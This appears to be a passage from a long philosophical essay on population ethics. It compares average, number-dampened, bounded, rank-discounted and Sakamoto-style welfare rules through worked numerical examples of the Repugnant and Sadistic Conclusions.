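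In a comment on the 2026 post, the philosopher Chris Bertram objected that we cannot separate the children who will actually be born from the hypothetical ones, because a policy affects which children are born. Quiggin replied that in the case of the family, we should count, for each option, the people who would exist if the family took it. That answers Bertram, because it specifies whom to count under each option. Total and average utilitarianism already count people this way.

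A stricter restriction would give weight only to people who actually exist, even when evaluating options in which others would exist. W. V. Quine suggested something like this. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) shows that it goes wrong when choices come in sequence. Suppose you can first either create Alice alone, at welfare 2, or go on to a second choice. There you can create Alice at 1 and Bob at 7, or Alice alone at 3. Suppose also that you would in fact create Alice alone at the first step, but would create both people if you reached the second.

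At the second step both would count as actual, and their average of 4 is higher than the 3 Alice would have alone. At the first step only Alice is actual. You foresee that going on would leave her at 1, so you stop and she gets 2. You have followed the rule at every step, yet Alice is alone at welfare 2 when she could have been alone at welfare 3. The version that adds up welfare fails in the same way. Quiggin does not need this restriction, since he wants to count everyone who would exist under each option. But without it, the idea that only actual people matter no longer supports averaging.

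Richard Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, argued in reply to Quiggin that when we see a happy child we should think it good that the child exists, and that consistency over time suggests it would have been good before the child's conception too. Quiggin answered that parents can reasonably say they would have fewer children if they had their time again, without regretting any of the children they have. Many parents probably do think this way, but their view does not fit averaging very well. Once the fifth child is alive at welfare 8, the family's average is still 0.4 lower than it would have been, so an averager should still think it would have been better if the child had never been born.

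### One superb life and a billion slightly less good ones

Quiggin's judgement about the family applies to populations of any size. Suppose one population is a single person with welfare 101, and another is a billion people who each have welfare 100. The single person is better off than everyone in the larger population, so the smaller population has the higher average and averaging ranks it above the larger one.

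Quiggin has two answers to this objection, which goes back to Parfit. The first is that human beings are social, so a solitary person would not live well and the supposedly better population cannot exist. The second is that the theory is meant to guide families and political communities that start from an existing population, not to compare populations in the abstract. Quiggin expects that world population could fall gradually from billions to hundreds of millions while living standards rise. At some point, perhaps at 100 million people, sustaining a modern civilisation might become impossible, and people might then need encouragement to have more children.

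This changes only the size of the example. A hundred million people at welfare 10.1 still rank above eight billion at welfare 10, and human sociability doesn't rule out that comparison. Quiggin would presumably accept the result, which is less startling than the single-life case. But someone who objects to the single life because 999,999,999 good lives are missing has a similar reason to object here.

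Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991) discusses a smaller case, also from Parfit. Adam and Eve are alone in the world, each with a lifetime welfare of 100. They can create a hundred people with a welfare of 99 each, without lowering their own welfare. The total would rise from 200 to 10,100, but the average would fall to about 99.02, so averaging makes it wrong to create them. Sider objects that the new people would have lives well worth living, and that quantity seems to have some value, particularly when there are so few people.

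The case is worse for averaging if Adam and Eve could prevent the hundred births only by reducing their own welfare to 99.5. The average would then be 99.5 without the births and 99.02 with them, so under averaging, Adam and Eve should make themselves worse off to keep the hundred from existing. This is hard to defend as concern for the members of a group, since nobody would gain and both existing members would be worse off.

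Greaves calls the general principle the Mere Addition Principle: adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse if everyone else's welfare stays the same. She reports that many people are willing to give up the principle on reflection, but she finds it puzzling that adding people could make things worse when they are, if anything, glad to be alive and hurt nobody. An averager can only answer that an outcome's value depends on the population as a whole, and that the average life in it has become slightly less good.

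### Improving a miserable population by adding misery

Suppose one person exists, at welfare −100. Adding a million people at −99 raises the average to about −99.000001. Under averaging, this is an improvement of almost one unit, even though total welfare falls from −100 to about −99 million.

The average can rise even if the first person becomes worse off. If the arrival of the million lowered that person's welfare from −100 to −1,000, the average would still rise to about −99.001. Averaging would therefore rank this outcome above the original one, in which only the first person suffered, even though that person would now suffer far more and a million others would have terrible lives.

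Under the total view, or a critical-level view with a level of zero or more, adding a bad life is never an improvement. The hybrid rule of Blackorby and colleagues, which uses averages for part of its range, avoids the problem by switching to the plain sum when average welfare is zero or below. Someone who favors averaging could adopt the same fix, but would lose the advantage of not having to know where zero is.

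Quiggin's restriction to real communities doesn't help either. The problem arises for an average over everyone who ever lives only if human life has been bad on the whole, but it arises for an average over one family or country whenever that group is miserable enough. If four family members each have welfare −10, a child at −9 raises the average to −9.8, so averaging favours the birth.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

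A population with good lives produces a related result. Start with world A and compare two additions.

| | World A | Add one person at −10 | Add 100 people at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,100 |
| Total welfare | 10,000 | 9,990 | 10,500 |
| Average welfare | 10 | 9.98 | 9.55 |

Under averaging, adding a hundred good lives and adding one bad life are both bad, but adding the good lives is worse, a result called the Sadistic Conclusion.

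The newcomers lower the average by their total shortfall below the existing average, divided by the new population. The person at −10 falls 20 units short, which lowers the average by about 0.02. The hundred people at 5 each fall 5 units short, or 500 in total, which lowers it by about 0.45. Even five people at 5 would lower the average more than the one person at −10.

Critical-level utilitarianism also has sadistic conclusions, but under it the value of adding people does not depend on who else exists. Under averaging, adding the same five people would improve a world whose average was 4. Adding them to world A is worse than adding a life of suffering only because the people already there are so well off.

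Stuart Armstrong's post *Embracing the Sadistic Conclusion*, which a reader quoted in the discussion of Leong's essay, calls the conclusion "practically void of content". Both additions above make things worse, and Armstrong's later comments suggest that he finds the Sadistic Conclusion less bad than the Repugnant Conclusion. He agreed that a theory is refuted if it counts merely adding a life not worth living as an overall improvement, but he thought that no serious theory does so. Simple averaging does, as the million people at −99 show, so someone who shares Armstrong's view of the Sadistic Conclusion still has to reject averaging for miserable populations.

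### Does an early death raise the average?

Critics have often concluded that average utilitarianism favours the death of anyone less happy than average, which is true only if the average is taken at a single moment. Measuring welfare over whole lives removes the problem. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys only 900, on a scale where the best we do today is 10. The death of the person at 900 would raise the momentary average from then on, even though that person is very happy.

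Averaging over whole lives gives the opposite answer. Suppose 1,000 people would each live for 80 years, 999 of them with 1,000 units a year and one with 900. Their lifetime totals are 80,000 and 72,000, and the average is 79,992. If the less happy person dies at 40, their lifetime total drops to 36,000 but still counts, and the average falls to 79,956.

Grill points out an exception, in which someone's remaining life would be so bad that each further moment reduces their lifetime welfare. An early death then does raise the average, but it also raises the total, and the claim that such a death could make things better is not strange. Grill adds that this would still not show that anyone should cause the death.

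Lifetime averaging does nothing about below-average births, however. Hurka supposes that people so far have had lives containing 100,000 units on average, and that because of a change in the climate all future lives will contain 90,000. The best lives today would contain 1,000 on the same scale. Each new life would still lower the average, so averaging requires people to stop having children and let the human race die out. (How happy past people were should perhaps not matter to this decision at all, which is a separate objection.)

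Hurka also asks why we should add up happiness within a life but average it between lives. Adding within a life has the odd result that a life with 1 unit a year is better than a century at 1,000 a year if it lasts more than 100,000 years. Averaging within lives too would avoid that result but bring back the early-death objection. Someone who had enjoyed 1,000 units a year, and could expect only 900 a year from now on, would lower their own average by staying alive.

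Grill's account of welfare suggests an answer to Hurka. It may not make sense to say how well off a person is at a single moment, because relationships and accomplishments don't divide into moments, and the order in which pleasures come may affect how good a life is. If so, the averager can start with the welfare of a whole life instead of adding up moments. This defence seems reasonable, but it makes the reply to the early-death objection depend on a theory of welfare. A hedonist who measures a life by the pleasure in each moment would still need to answer Hurka.

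### The case for averaging in spite of its results

The most direct defence is Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015). Pressman grants that philosophers have nearly reached a consensus that the view is absurd, but argues that we should endorse it. He notes that seemingly every theory of population ethics has implications that are hard to accept. The impossibility theorems support him, so unwelcome results alone cannot refute averaging. We have to compare them with the results of its rivals. It is debatable whether the single superb life and the Sadistic Conclusion are worse, since total utilitarians have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and defenders of a positive critical level have sadistic conclusions of their own. But averaging, unlike either of those rivals, can count a million lives of torment as an improvement.

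Grill is more cautious than Pressman. He dismisses the early-death objection but concedes that his own modified view still favors very small populations in some cases and implies the Sadistic Conclusion. He hopes further changes will deal with these problems. His sympathy for averaging is also mostly limited to future people, whose lives he thinks may have value only collectively. It seems good to him that future generations live well, but not that they include one more ordinary good life.

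Gustafsson and Mogensen instead reply that the usual objections appeal to moral intuitions about particular cases, which do not move the people behind the veil, who are trying only to secure their own ends. If the right principles are the ones that such people would choose, the objections have no force within the theory. Gustafsson and Mogensen recognise that the objections might instead be reasons to reject the whole contractualist approach. The miserable population makes this worry serious. Someone certain to exist would rather take a random place among a million people at −99 than be the one person at −100, but this sensible preference about one's own life gives no reason to think that the million should exist.

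## Total concern that grows more slowly than population

Constant weight has its least welcome implications for enormous populations, while a fixed total has some of its least welcome ones for tiny populations, such as that Adam and Eve should not create a hundred happy people. A natural compromise is a rule that works much like total welfare when few people exist and like average welfare when many do. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed rules of this kind, which philosophers call variable-value views. Hurka starts from the idea that extra people add more value when the population is low than when it is high, even apart from their effects on those who already exist.

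Sider reports that Hurka supports this thought with an analogy to endangered species. We will go to great trouble to save the last few members of a species simply because so few are left. If the same is true of people, adding some to a nearly empty world would improve it a lot, while a crowded world would improve much only if people's lives got better.

The analogy is suggestive, but we may want to save the last few tigers so that the species survives. We can want that without thinking that a tiger's welfare matters more when tigers are rare. Hurka's rules give less weight to each individual's welfare as numbers grow, so they need more support than the analogy gives them.

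Ng (1989) reached a similar rule by a different argument in *What should we do about future generations?*. Parfit had hoped to find a "Theory X" that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without other unacceptable results. Ng proved that no such theory can also satisfy both the Mere Addition Principle and Non-Antiegalitarianism, which says that a population with equal welfare is better than one of the same size with unequal welfare and a lower average. His reasoning is close to Huemer's two-step argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

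Ng's substitute, Theory X′, maximises a total in which each person's weight shrinks as the population grows. It violates the Mere Addition Principle, though only in cases where Ng finds the principle less compelling. Ng thought that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion and use the plain total for impartial comparisons, but that we might use Theory X′ where our own interests are at stake and we choose to be partial. On this view, the shrinking weight is a concession to self-interest, whereas for Hurka it reflects how good the outcomes are.

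### Growth at a constant rate

The simplest intermediate rules set W(N) = N^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose world A has 1,000 people at welfare 10 and world B has 100,000 people at welfare 1. The two worlds tie when θ is 1/2.

If average welfare falls by a factor of r, the population must grow by a factor of r^(1/θ) to make up for it. The table shows how many people with poorer lives it takes to match world A.

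| Growth exponent θ | People needed at welfare 1 | People needed at welfare 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1/2 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 1/4 | 10 million | 10^15 |
| 1/10 | 10^13 | 10^33 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The numbers in the table rise very steeply as θ falls, but they are finite for every θ above zero. Adding one more person to the number in the table makes the larger population better, so all of these rules lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

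Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, shows why slower growth in total concern is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that enough extra people can always make up for a slight fall in welfare. Then we can start with excellent lives and reduce welfare by 1% at a time, adding people at each step so that the outcome never gets worse. At θ = 1/2, each step needs about 2% more people, and roughly 690 steps take welfare from 10 to below 0.01, with a population about a million times its original size. A rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore treat some slight fall in welfare as a loss that no number of extra people could make up for.

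Even logarithmic growth in total concern doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If total concern were the natural logarithm of N + 1, it would take about 10^30 people at welfare 1 to match world A, and about 10^3000 at welfare 0.01. Bossert and colleagues prove that a rule in this family avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if W(N) has an upper limit, and the logarithm has none.

### An upper limit on total concern

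A convenient rule with a limit is W(N) = kN/(k + N), where k is a positive constant. Total concern is close to N while N is much smaller than k. It reaches half of k when N equals k, and then creeps towards k without ever getting there. The value of an outcome is

V = [kN/(k + N)] × (average welfare) = k × (sum of welfare) / (k + N).

The expression on the right is k times the average welfare of a group made up of N real people and k imaginary people whose welfare is zero. When N is far below k, adding a real person hardly changes the size of the group, so the ranking follows the sum of welfare. When N is far above k, the imaginary people make little difference, and the ranking follows the ordinary average.

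With k = 10,000, world A scores 10,000 × 10,000/11,000, or about 9,091. World B scores 10,000 × 100,000/110,000, which is the same. A and B tie again, but the bounded rule treats lives poorer than those in B differently. At θ = 1/2, a billion people at welfare 0.01 would match world A. Under the bounded rule, a population at welfare 0.01 can never score more than 100, and a population at 0.9 can never score more than 9,000, so neither can be as good as A, however large it is.

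The block in Arrhenius's sequence comes between 0.91 and 0.9. Ten million people at 0.91 are exactly as good as world A, but no number of people at 0.9 would be. Lives at these two levels are almost indistinguishable, so it is odd that adding people can make up for the lower welfare at 0.91 but not at 0.9. Still, anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to accept a break like this somewhere.

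Break-even welfare under this rule is N/(k + N) times the existing average. In world A that is about 0.91, so adding a person at welfare 4 counts as an improvement, as most people would expect. But the multiple rises towards 1 as the population grows. Blackorby and colleagues report that this happens under any number-dampened rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, if the multiple is always between zero and one and never falls as N rises. Such a rule therefore approaches averaging for large populations.

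The objections to averaging therefore return once the population is large enough. When k is 10,000, a million people at welfare 10 score about 99,010. A population at welfare 9.9 can never score more than 99,000, whatever its size, so a million people at 10 ranks above any number of people at 9.9.

### How many people is a lot?

Power rules have no built-in scale, so multiplying the populations of two worlds by the same number doesn't change their ranking, although it can reverse the ranking under a bounded rule.

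| Smaller world | Larger world | Scores at θ = 1/2 | Scores at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 10 | 10,000 people at 1 | 100 and 100 | 990 and 5,000 |
| 1,000 people at 10 | 100,000 people at 1 | 316 and 316 | 9,091 and 9,091 |
| 10,000 people at 10 | 1 million people at 1 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 50,000 and 9,901 |

Someone who adopts the bounded rule must therefore say which absolute numbers of people count as small and large. Blackorby and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without considering how many people the solar system or the universe could support. That would confuse how good an outcome is with whether it is possible. Hurka could reply that many sensible judgements involve a scale that nobody can state exactly. But the choice of k makes a great difference here. If k is 1,000, A is more than five times as good as B, whereas if k is 1 million, B is about nine times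 as good as A.

The scale also makes the value of creating someone depend on people whom nobody can affect, which seems absurd. Sider discusses a case from James Hudson in which someone can create a hermit who will have a good life and never interact with anyone. Suppose the hermit's welfare is 4, k is 10,000, and the only other people who ever live are the 1,000 in world A. Break-even welfare is 0.91, so creating the hermit makes things better. If we then discover that there were also 9,000 ancient Egyptians at welfare 10, break-even welfare rises to 5 and creating the hermit makes things worse.

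Hudson claimed that the case refutes every compromise between total and average utilitarianism. Sider disproved this by constructing a compromise that weights people by rank, under which adding a good life is always an improvement. But with equal weights the problem is unavoidable, because constant weight is the only separable rule of the form W(N) × (average welfare). The unaffected population can also determine which theory an intermediate rule resembles. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that many non-additive rules agree with some additive rule when the background population is large enough.

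### When most lives are bad

If 100 people each have welfare −10 and θ is 1/2, total concern is 10 and the value is −100. Adding one more person at welfare −1, without changing anyone else's welfare, lowers the sum of welfare from −1,000 to −1,001 but raises the value to about −99.6.

The newcomer's bad life contributes about −0.1. Adding the newcomer also slightly reduces the weight on the other hundred people, so their misery counts for about 0.5 less. Under the rule, the change is therefore an improvement, even though it adds a bad life and benefits nobody.

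Break-even welfare is about −5 here, and for other values of θ it is about −10 × (1 − θ). At θ = 0.9, adding the person at −1 would just fail to count as an improvement, but adding someone at −0.9 would count as one. Every θ below 1 leaves some range of bad lives whose addition counts in favour of an outcome, though the range narrows as the weight gets closer to constant.

Bounded rules also limit how bad widespread misery can be. With k = 10,000, a million people at −10 score about −99,010, and no number of people at −10 can score below −100,000. Adding a trillion more people in the same condition makes the outcome only about 1% worse, and the rule still ranks it above an outcome with just a million people at −10.2. The rule was meant to limit the value of very many slightly good lives, but it is hard to see why anyone would want the same limit on suffering.

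Hurka later suggested a fix, which Blackorby and colleagues call restricted number-dampened utilitarianism. It uses the dampened rule when average welfare is positive and the plain total when the average is zero or negative. Adding a bad life to a miserable population then always makes the outcome worse, and there is no limit to how bad the outcome can get.

But the repair makes each person's weight depend on whether average welfare is positive or negative. In a population of a million with k = 10,000, the weight is about 0.01 if the average is just above zero and 1 if it is just below. An average of 0.001 gives a score of about 10, and an average of −0.001 gives −1,000. The agent also has to know which level of welfare counts as zero.

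### Calibrating the rule to a professor's life

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, ask how slowly the weight per person must shrink for a variable-value rule to agree with one modest judgement. Most discussions of variable-value views concern which general principles they satisfy. Spears and Stefánsson are addressing people who think that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though they do not think so themselves.

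The judgement concerns a very good life by present standards, such as that of a happy professor in a rich country. Spears and Stefánsson expect readers to agree that adding such a life, with no effect on anyone else, does not make the history of humanity worse, even if the future turns out to be vast and splendid. Their example assumes the following population.

| Group | Number of people | Average welfare |
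|---|---|---|
| Past people | 120 billion | 1 |
| People with excellent lives by present standards | 1 billion | 2 |
| Future people | 1 trillion | 10 |

Spears and Stefánsson calibrate the rule W(N) = 1 − e^(−N/α), where α has much the same role as k. Total concern is nearly proportional to population when N is far below α, and levels off at 1 when N is far above it. Average welfare across everyone in the table is about 9, so adding another professor at welfare 2 would lower it. For the addition not to make things worse, break-even welfare must be at most 2, or about 22% of the average. The growth exponent must therefore be at least about 0.78 at a population of more than a trillion. Spears and Stefánsson find that this requires an α of at least 2.35 trillion.

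Spears and Stefánsson then apply the rule to the ten billion excellent lives in Parfit's original example and calculate how many people with 1% of that welfare would be better. Under constant weight, any number over 1 trillion would be. Under the calibrated rule, the threshold is about 1.30 trillion. They also calibrate a rule that weights people by their rank in welfare, which puts the threshold at 1.13 trillion. They call both views nearly totalist, because anyone who finds the verdict repugnant at 1 trillion should presumably find it repugnant at 1.13 or 1.30 trillion.

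They compare this with a result of the economist Matthew Rabin about risk. Rabin showed that if someone who maximises expected utility always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. An attitude that looks reasonable for small stakes therefore implies an extreme one for large stakes. Similarly, a variable-value view must either stay close to the total or count the professor's life as a loss in a splendid future.

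These figures depend heavily on the ten billion people in Parfit's example. If we start with 20 billion excellent lives, it takes about 4.4 trillion people at 1% of their welfare to match them under the same calibrated rule, compared with 2 trillion under constant weight. If we start with about 24 billion or more, no number of such people is enough. A defender of the rule could therefore say that it differs sharply from total utilitarianism for populations not much larger than Parfit's.

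This defence works only if the judgement about the professor holds for a future of about a trillion people and fails for much larger ones. Someone who would still welcome the professor's life if there were a quadrillion future people at welfare 10 needs an α roughly a thousand times as large. To welcome it however many future people there were, they would need a growth exponent of about 0.8 or more at every population size. Total concern would then have no upper limit, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return for every starting population. The judgement doesn't seem to depend on whether the future contains a trillion people or a quadrillion, so the argument is more damaging than it appears from the figure of 1.30 trillion.

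Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could avoid this problem by limiting how much one person's welfare can contribute. If a future life at welfare 10 contributes only 4, while the professor's still contributes 2, the professor is much closer to the average, and the same calculation gives an α of about 0.8 trillion. With that α, ten billion people with excellent lives are better than any number of people who each contribute 1% as much.

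The drawback is that some very large gains to people who are already well off would add almost nothing to the value of an outcome. Spears and Stefánsson expect many people to dislike this, though they accept that some may find it plausible in its own right. A defender of variable value would then limit both the number of people who count fully and the amount of welfare that counts in each life.

### Why the Sadistic Conclusion follows

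A rule with an upper limit on total concern avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones. With k = 10,000, adding one person at welfare −10 to world A lowers its score from 9,091 to 9,081, while adding a hundred people at 0.5 lowers it to 9,054. Those hundred lives are good but below the break-even level of 0.91, so each lowers the score slightly, and together they lower it more than the one bad life does.

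Bossert and colleagues generalize this with a theorem that covers a broad class of rules, including number-dampened and critical-level utilitarianism. Under a rule in this class, the value of a population in which everyone is equally well off is a factor that never falls as the population grows, multiplied by the amount by which welfare exceeds some reference level. The theorem also needs a condition on unequal populations. If we keep adding people at welfare 5 to any group, the outcome must eventually be no better than the same number of people all at 5.1, and no worse than the same number all at 4.9. The same must hold for every other welfare level and every margin, however narrow.

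In other words, any fixed group becomes negligible among a large enough number of people all at the same level. Given this condition, every rule in the class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion. For a bounded W(N), the proof starts with a very large population of good lives. Adding one bad life hardly changes its value. Adding an enormous number of slightly good lives lowers the value to roughly that of a population in which every life is slightly good. Total concern is already near its limit, so the extra numbers can't make up for the fall.

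(The definition matters here. Blackorby and colleagues define the Sadistic Conclusion by comparing whole populations of bad lives with whole populations of good ones, and number-dampened rules never rank the bad population higher.)

Power rules do worse than the theorem requires, because they imply both the Sadistic Conclusion and the Repugnant Conclusion. At θ = 1/2, adding one person at −10 to world A reduces its score from 316.2 to 315.8, while adding a hundred people at welfare 1 reduces it to 304.5. Adding the person with negative welfare therefore ranks higher, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. The Repugnant Conclusion follows because total concern has no limit. Power rules have both problems even though they lie between total utilitarianism, which implies only the Repugnant Conclusion, and averaging, which implies only the Sadistic Conclusion.

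Some rules in the class violate the limit condition and avoid both conclusions. One is Sider's rank-based rule. Another multiplies a bounded W(N) by the welfare of the worst-off person, so one person at 0.1 determines the welfare term however many others live at 10. Under both rules, a few people can make a substantial difference to the value of a population of any size.

### A rule that avoids both conclusions

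Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs rules outside this class that avoid both conclusions while satisfying several standard conditions. The rules are impartial between people, count any gain that harms nobody as an improvement, and never rank an outcome as worse after a transfer that makes two people's welfare more equal without changing its sum. One of them is also continuous, so when population sizes are fixed, a small enough change in welfare cannot reverse a strict ranking.

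The continuous rule adds two terms. One increases with the sum of welfare, optionally adjusted for inequality, but can never exceed a fixed limit. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which for N people is the Nth root of the product of their welfare levels. If anyone's welfare is zero or less, this second term is zero.

For a huge population of barely good lives, the first term is close to its limit, but the second term is tiny. A population of excellent lives can score above that limit because its geometric mean is high, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because adding good lives raises the first term, while adding bad lives lowers it and reduces the second term to zero.

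Adding one neutral life creates a problem for the rule. Suppose the first term is the arctangent of total welfare, so it can never exceed about 1.57. World A then scores about 11.57, of which 10 comes from the geometric mean. If we add one person at welfare zero, the geometric mean drops to zero and the score falls to about 1.57. A world containing only one person, at welfare 1, would score about 1.79. The rule therefore ranks a single modestly good life above a thousand excellent lives plus one neutral life.

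Sakamoto makes the same point with a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people, which would lose most of its value if one person at zero were added. No improvement in the other lives could restore that value. The alternative is to give up continuity. Sakamoto's second rule ranks populations first by the total welfare of people at or below zero, and uses good lives only to break ties. Adding one person with a very slightly bad life then makes the outcome worse, however much the happy people gain.

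These results show that both conclusions can logically be avoided, but Sakamoto recommends neither rule and calls the escape superficial. Sakamoto also proves that slightly stronger requirements bring the conflict back. The first is that there should be no fixed welfare level at which a large enough population would be better than any given population of good lives. The second is that adding a better group to a population should never be worse than adding a worse group. No rule can satisfy both and also be continuous, favour equality in a minimal sense, count every harmless gain as an improvement, and have a break-even level for at least one population. The second requirement is close to separability, so Sakamoto concludes that we must choose between keeping separability and avoiding the weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

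### Do lives add less when they are alike?

The drawbacks of intermediate rules would be easier to accept if there were an independent reason for total concern to grow more slowly than population. One possible reason is that there may be only so many kinds of worthwhile human life, so as the population grows, each new life increasingly resembles lives that others have already lived.

An online essay, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, develops this idea by comparing populations with the years of a single life. Two years at happiness 1 seem clearly better than one year at 1.01, which supports adding up happiness across years. But if you took a pill each year that erased your memory, the case for adding would seem weaker, because you might repeat the same experiences. Similarly, ten different people seem better than ten identical people who are equally happy, and a hundred identical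 copies of our universe don't seem much better than one.

The essay also distinguishes repeatable from non-repeatable goods. Eating the same ice cream twice is plausibly worth twice as much as eating it once, even if you forget the first time. But a musician who writes a song, forgets it and then writes the same song again has not achieved twice as much. Perhaps we should add up repeatable goods in full and count non-repeatable ones only to the extent that they vary.

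A simple reply is that an experience is no worse for having occurred before. If you enjoy an evening and then learn somebody had an identical one last week, you have no reason to think yours was less good. A reader of the essay makes a related point about rescues. Suppose we can save either eleven identical people or ten different ones. The eleven could argue that we should save them because there is one more of them, and each of their lives is just as valuable to the person living it.

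A defender of variety can accept that each experience is equally good for the person who has it, and still hold that a second instance adds less value to the world than the first. This is consistent, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on something other than how well people's lives go for them. That may be right for songs and discoveries, but it is much less plausible for pain, since a second person's agony seems just as bad as the first's, even if their suffering is exactly alike.

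Similarity also gives little support to the rules Hurka and Ng proposed. Their weights depend on how many people there are, not on how much they differ, so a million identical lives would get the same total concern as a million varied ones at the same welfare. Human lives also vary so much that the tapering might not begin until the population was far larger than today's. If so, even someone who cares about variety should give people nearly constant weight in any decision we now face.

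## A limited total shared unequally, and infinite populations

Most of the rules so far give everyone in a population the same weight. An agent can also limit total concern and give some people much larger shares of it than others. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose a rule of this kind, rank-discounted utilitarianism. It orders people from the worst off to the best off and gives the person at rank r a weight of β^r, where β is a constant between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the value of an outcome is

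V = β × u₁ + β² × u₂ + … + β^N × u_N,

where u₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person and u_N that of the best-off. (The full version also has a critical level and can transform the welfare numbers before weighting them.)

The weights form a geometric series, so total concern is

W(N) = β × (1 − β^N) / (1 − β),

which never exceeds β/(1 − β), however many people there are. If β is 0.99, the limit is 99. The table shows how quickly the lowest ranks use it up.

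| Rank | Weight at that rank | Share of the limit used up to that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 69 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 230 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 459 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 99.996% |

World A, with 1,000 people at welfare 10, scores about 990. World B, with 100,000 people at welfare 1, scores 99. A is therefore ten times as good as B, as it is under averaging.

When everyone is equally well off, the rule works like a variable-value view with an upper limit. At β = 0.99 the growth exponent is 0.95 for a population of ten, 0.58 for a hundred and 0.0004 for a thousand. The rule also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. World A scores 989.96, and a population at welfare 9.99 cannot score more than 989.01, however large it is.

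Suppose all generations would be equally well off, and the present one can make a sacrifice that gives each later generation the same small benefit. With constant weights, the sacrifice is always worth making if enough generations follow, while if the worst off have absolute priority, it is never worth making. Asheim and Zuber want a rule between these extremes. Under the rank rule with β = 0.99 and one person in each generation, the present person should give up at most 99 times what each later person gains, however many later people there are.

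Under this rule, unlike under averaging, adding a bad life always makes the outcome worse, even if everyone else is more miserable. But as with the bounded rules, the limit applies to suffering too. A thousand people at welfare −10 score −989.96, and adding more people at −10 can't bring the score below −990.

Adding a good life can also make things worse. A newcomer moves everyone better off than them up by one rank, which cuts each of those people's weights by 1%, while people who are worse off keep their ranks and weights. If N people all have welfare m, break-even welfare is (1 − β^N) × m. In world A this is 9.9996, so adding a person at welfare 4 lowers the world's value, from 990 to 984.

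Adding a hundred people at welfare 1 would lower the score to 425, whereas adding one person at −10 would lower it only to 970. The rule therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Asheim and Zuber show that the rule avoids the stronger Very Sadistic Conclusion, which is that for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives would be worse. The simple version avoids it because a population of good lives always scores above zero.

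### Sider's geometric rule

Sider's compromise between total and average utilitarianism also uses geometric weights, but it lists people with welfare of zero or more separately, starting with the best off, from people with negative welfare, starting with the worst off. The weights in each list are 1, 1/r, 1/r² and so on, where r is slightly above 1. If 1/r is 0.99, the weights in each list add up to at most 100, and worlds A and B score about 1,000 and 100.

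Because the list of good lives starts with the best off, adding a good life is always an improvement. When a newcomer joins the list, everyone below moves down a place, so the person now at each place is at least as well off as the person who was there before. The list also becomes one place longer, and its sum rises.

Sider's rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but favours inequality among good lives. Suppose one person in world A rises to welfare 11 while 500 others fall to 9. Those 500 are in the last places, with a combined weight of about 0.65, so the change is an improvement under Sider's rule. Asheim and Zuber's later paper, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018), points out that when all lives are good, the rule favours any transfer of welfare from a poorer person to a richer one. By Ng's theorem, a rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must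 either favour inequality in some cases, like Sider's, or reject some harmless additions of good lives, like Asheim and Zuber's.

Sider did not endorse the rule, both because of its extreme results about distribution and because of a variant of the hermit case. Suppose someone will create two hermits, with welfare of either 9 and 5 or 8 and 7. If nobody else ever lives, 8 and 7 is better, by 14.93 to 13.95. But if 200 ancient Egyptians had lives at 8.5, 9 and 5 is better, because the hermit at 9 ranks above all the Egyptians and gets the full weight of 1, whereas hermits at 8 and 7 rank below them and get weights of about 0.13.

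### The rank rule in large populations

At β = 0.99, the worst-off person counts about 23,000 times as much as the 1,000th worst-off. In a population of eight billion, the 459 worst-off people would receive 99% of total concern.

This happens because the weights depend on the number of people who rank lower, not on their share of the population. If half the population is poor and half is rich, the poor half receives 62% of total concern when there are 100 people, but 99.3% when there are 1,000. Asheim and Zuber prove that as we repeatedly copy a population, the rule approaches leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and considers the next worst off only to break a tie.

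A β closer to 1 spreads the weight more widely. For the poorest billion of ten billion people to receive only half of the total weight, β must be about 7 × 10^−10 below 1. But that value suits only populations of roughly that size, so the rank rule has the same problem of scale as the bounded rule has with its constant k.

*Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (Spears and Budolfson, 2019) gives the example of an ordinary policy programme that would take 10 units of welfare from each of 100 people at welfare 100 and give 8 units to each of 100 people at welfare 10. Under the rank rule, we can't evaluate the programme without knowing how many people rank between the two groups, including people on other continents, in ancient Egypt and in the far future. At β = 0.999, the programme makes things worse if nobody ranks between them, and better if at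 least 124 people do.

They also show that the rule can favour a change in which one person gains slightly and everyone else loses, including the worst-off person. Suppose that in a population of 3,000 the person at rank 2 gains 1, the worst-off person loses 0.1, the next 1,998 people lose 0.001 each, and the thousand best-off people lose 100 each, and that everyone keeps the same rank. At β = 0.99 the weighted gain is 0.98 and the weighted losses total about 0.2. The losses of the thousand best-off people contribute only 0.00002 to that total.

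### The Snobbish Conclusion

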